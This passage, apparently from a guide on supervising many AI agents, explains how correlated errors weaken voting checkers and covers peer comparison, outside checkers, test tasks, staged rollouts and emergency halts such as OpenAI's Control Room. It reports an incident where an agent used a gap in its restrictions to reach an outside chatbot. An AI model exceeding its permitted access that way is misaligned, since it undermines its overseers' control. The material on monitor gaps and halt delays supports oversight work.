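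The same limit applies to robots. In the 2012 foraging experiment, averaging 40 estimates of north with independent errors would reduce the typical error to about a sixth of a single robot's. If a nearby magnet had disturbed all the compasses and produced a correlation of 0.3 between their errors, the average's typical error would have been 56% of a single robot's.

Software agents give verdicts more often than numbers. Suppose five checkers vote on whether a piece of work is correct, and each is wrong 10% of the time.

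| How the checkers' errors are related | Majority wrong | All five wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.86% | 0.001% |
| 2% of cases fool all five, and other errors are independent | 2.5% | 2.0% |
| All five always err together | 10% | 10% |

In the middle row, each checker is still wrong 10% of the time, and only a fifth of its errors come from the shared weakness, but this almost triples the majority's error rate. About four in five of the majority's mistakes are unanimous, so a supervisor who reviews only split votes would miss most of them.

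*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) warns that adding model judges may make a group more likely to accept a wrong answer if the judges share blind spots. For example, if each judge has a 60% chance of accepting a particular wrong answer, a majority of five judges accepts it 68% of the time.

### Do different companies' models make different mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers that models gave to multiple-choice questions. In a set of 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. In a set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% for random choice.

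Some questions have a wrong answer that would tempt anyone, which may explain part of this agreement. But models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies. A Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

These were mostly older models answering exam questions. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested newer models as judges that had to pick the better of two responses. The table shows their results on 400 pairs. "Frontier" here means GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 and three Gemini models.

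| Judges | Average accuracy | Average error correlation | Equivalent number of independent judges | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten, from five small open-weight models | 63% | 0.18 | 3.8 | 60.3% |
| GPT, Claude and Grok | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| All six frontier models | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| Six frontier and five open-weight judges | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

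A majority vote among three independent judges, each 92% accurate, would be right about 98% of the time. A vote among GPT, Claude and Grok was right 93.3% of the time, barely better than asking one of them. The three models made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Frontier models from different companies were about as correlated with each other as Gemini models were.

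The correlation between a frontier model's errors and an open-weight model's was only 0.07. However, the weaker judges made so many more mistakes that adding them didn't beat the vote of GPT, Claude and Grok. On a second set of questions, where the frontier models were less accurate, the mixed group did best, with 71.3% against 68.0%. Choosing checkers therefore means weighing the independence of their errors against their accuracy.

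*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), by contrast, seems to show that different models can make mostly different errors. When Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 checked agents' work against a list of requirements, their errors overlapped by only 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks. GPT-5.4 tended to be too strict on coding, while the other two were more permissive.

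A low overlap doesn't prove that errors are independent, though, because the overlap expected by chance depends on each checker's error rate. Suppose the overlap is the number of errors two checkers share, divided by the number that at least one of them makes. If each is wrong 10% of the time, independent errors would overlap by about 5%, so an overlap of 20% would be far more than chance predicts. If each is wrong 30% of the time, independent errors would overlap by about 18%, so 20% would be close to chance.

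*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, another kind of automated judge, and found that the errors of the two were also correlated. The evidence as a whole suggests that another company's model gives a partly independent check, but people should measure how independent it is on their own tasks.

### When no agent stands out

Comparing agents with their peers doesn't reveal an error that all of them share. The fault detection that Tarapore and colleagues gave their robots treats common behaviour as normal, so it would probably miss a fault that all 20 robots shared. If one robot did not have the fault, the others might report it as abnormal.

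Agreement among software agents can mislead a supervisor in the same way. If 100 agents on one model all conclude that a software library is safe to use, they may all have learned the same outdated fact in training. Their agreement would then be no stronger evidence than one agent's conclusion.

Comparing agents with their own past works better if the fault is new. Suppose a monitor normally raises about 13 alarms a day among 200 agents, as in the earlier example, and one day it raises 40. Independent failures would rarely produce more than 25. The supervisor should first check what the flagged agents have in common, such as a model version, a tool or a recent change to their instructions, because investigating all 40 separately at ten minutes each would take almost seven hours.

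This comparison can't reveal a weakness that the model has always had, because it affected the past runs too. Finding that kind of error requires information from outside the group.

### A different checker, or different evidence

A checker that runs on another model is one source of outside information. Song (2026) tested this in *When Does a Second Model Help?* with 30 items written by Claude Opus 4.6 (code, tutorials and presentation scripts), each with five planted errors. Two reviews by Opus 4.6, in fresh sessions, found 42.7% of the errors. One review by Opus 4.6 and one by a different model together found 56.7%.

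That is a useful gain, but it may come from the other model's ability, since two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest outside model, didn't do significantly worse than the mixed pair. A lightweight outside model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was no better than the original model reviewing its own work. Song had no raw output for the same-model reviews, so that side of the comparison is less certain. The mixed pair still missed more than two in five of the planted errors.

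A better model from the same company can also help. When Anthropic went back to the code change that had caused the deletion bug, Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug but Opus 4.6 didn't. Opus 4.7 found it only when given all the relevant code, which suggests that a checker's access to code matters as well as its model.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) likewise concludes that a judge is most useful when it reads evidence the worker didn't use. If both rely on the same outdated document, they can agree on a wrong answer even if they run on different models. The paper cites a comparison of rules for approving payments. A rule that counted independent sources blocked 0.9% of correct payments, while the best rule that counted votes blocked 7.4% at the same level of safety.

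Evidence from outside the models, such as a bank balance, a customer's receipt or a laboratory measurement, is often the strongest because it doesn't share the models' blind spots. But it can be slow or expensive to collect, and some tasks, such as improving the wording of a manual, have nothing comparable to measure.

A checker's error rate can also change when the workers improve. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* reports that stronger models' wrong answers pass fixed checks more often, and recommends remeasuring a checker's errors whenever the model it checks changes.

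### Test tasks with known answers

A supervisor can also insert tasks with known answers among the real ones. A sudden rise in failures on these tasks may reveal a shared fault, even if the agents all agree and report success.

How many test tasks this takes depends on how often the fault affects a task. Suppose a routing error affects 16% of tasks and always makes them fail. Twenty test tasks have a 97% chance of including at least one affected task. If the error affects only 0.8% of tasks, that chance falls to 15%, and an overseer would need about 370 test tasks to raise it to 95%. A healthy agent also fails sometimes, so the test tasks should be easy enough that it would rarely fail them.

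A small decline in quality is much harder to detect. If a change lowers an agent's success rate from 80% to 77%, a simple comparison needs about 2,900 test runs before the change and as many after it for an 80% chance of detecting the drop. Using the same tasks both times reduces the number somewhat. A large AI company can run tests of this size, but a supervisor with 100 agents can realistically detect only big drops.

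Test tasks also have to resemble the real work. A test that runs without a break would never have triggered Anthropic's deletion bug, which occurred only after an idle hour. Test tasks use computing time that could have gone to real work, and someone has to replace them as the work changes.

### Changing a few agents first

A supervisor can keep most agents on the old version of a model or tool and move a few to the new one. If the new version has a fault, those few agents will differ from the rest, so comparing agents with their peers can again reveal the problem. Moving only a few agents also limits the damage, since 90 of 100 agents avoid the fault if only ten have the new version.

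After the problems with Claude Code, Anthropic promised gradual releases, a broader set of tests and "soak periods", in which a change runs for a while before it reaches more people. These measures delay improvements, and also repairs if they go through the same process.

Gradual release can also create confusion if several changes overlap. Anthropic's three changes affected different groups of users on different schedules, so the combined effect looked like a broad and inconsistent decline. A fault would be easier to trace if each group of agents received one change at a time. Supervisors can do this only for the parts they control, such as their own instructions. They had no control over the 2025 routing error, which happened on Anthropic's servers.

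### Stopping every agent at once

When a shared fault is dangerous, finding and stopping the affected agents one by one may take too long. In November 2026, OpenAI described a central system for stopping the models in its research. OpenAI's *Control Room* reports that the system halts a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause the job.

A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), explains how Control Room works. A monitor sends it the job's identification number, and Control Room marks the job as stopped. The next time the job requests output from a model, the software running the model checks whether the job still has permission and rejects the request. The delay of up to 35 seconds occurs because this check uses stored information that can be slightly out of date. The system covers all of OpenAI's frontier research jobs, while the company's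 public services have separate shutdown methods.

An incident two months earlier shows why a tested halt matters. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) describes an agent that used a gap in its restrictions to send questions to an outside chatbot. An alert fired about 12 minutes after the first successful question, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The monitoring had worked, but the training run didn't stop automatically as expected, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

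If 100 agents each take an action every ten seconds, they take about 350 actions in 35 seconds and 90,000 in two and a half hours. If 0.8% of those actions are irreversible, as Anthropic estimated, that is about 3 irreversible actions in 35 seconds and 720 in two and a half hours.

A halt can't undo those actions. It also interrupts agents that are working correctly, and an agent stopped halfway through moving a customer database may leave the records in a worse state than if it had finished. Agents therefore need to save their progress often enough to resume or reverse unfinished work. OpenAI uses the halt alongside other protections, and its *Managing frontier AI risk* also lists sandboxing, blocking safeguards and monitoring.

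A small team could build a simple emergency stop by giving all its agents the same key to access the model and cancelling that key in an emergency. The team should test this in advance, since an agent may hold other passwords or have started a program that keeps running without the model.

If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, OpenAI's systems refuse all the requests it covers until it works again. This prevents a broken control system from leaving dangerous jobs running, but it also makes Control Room another component that all the agents share, so a fault there can stop them all.
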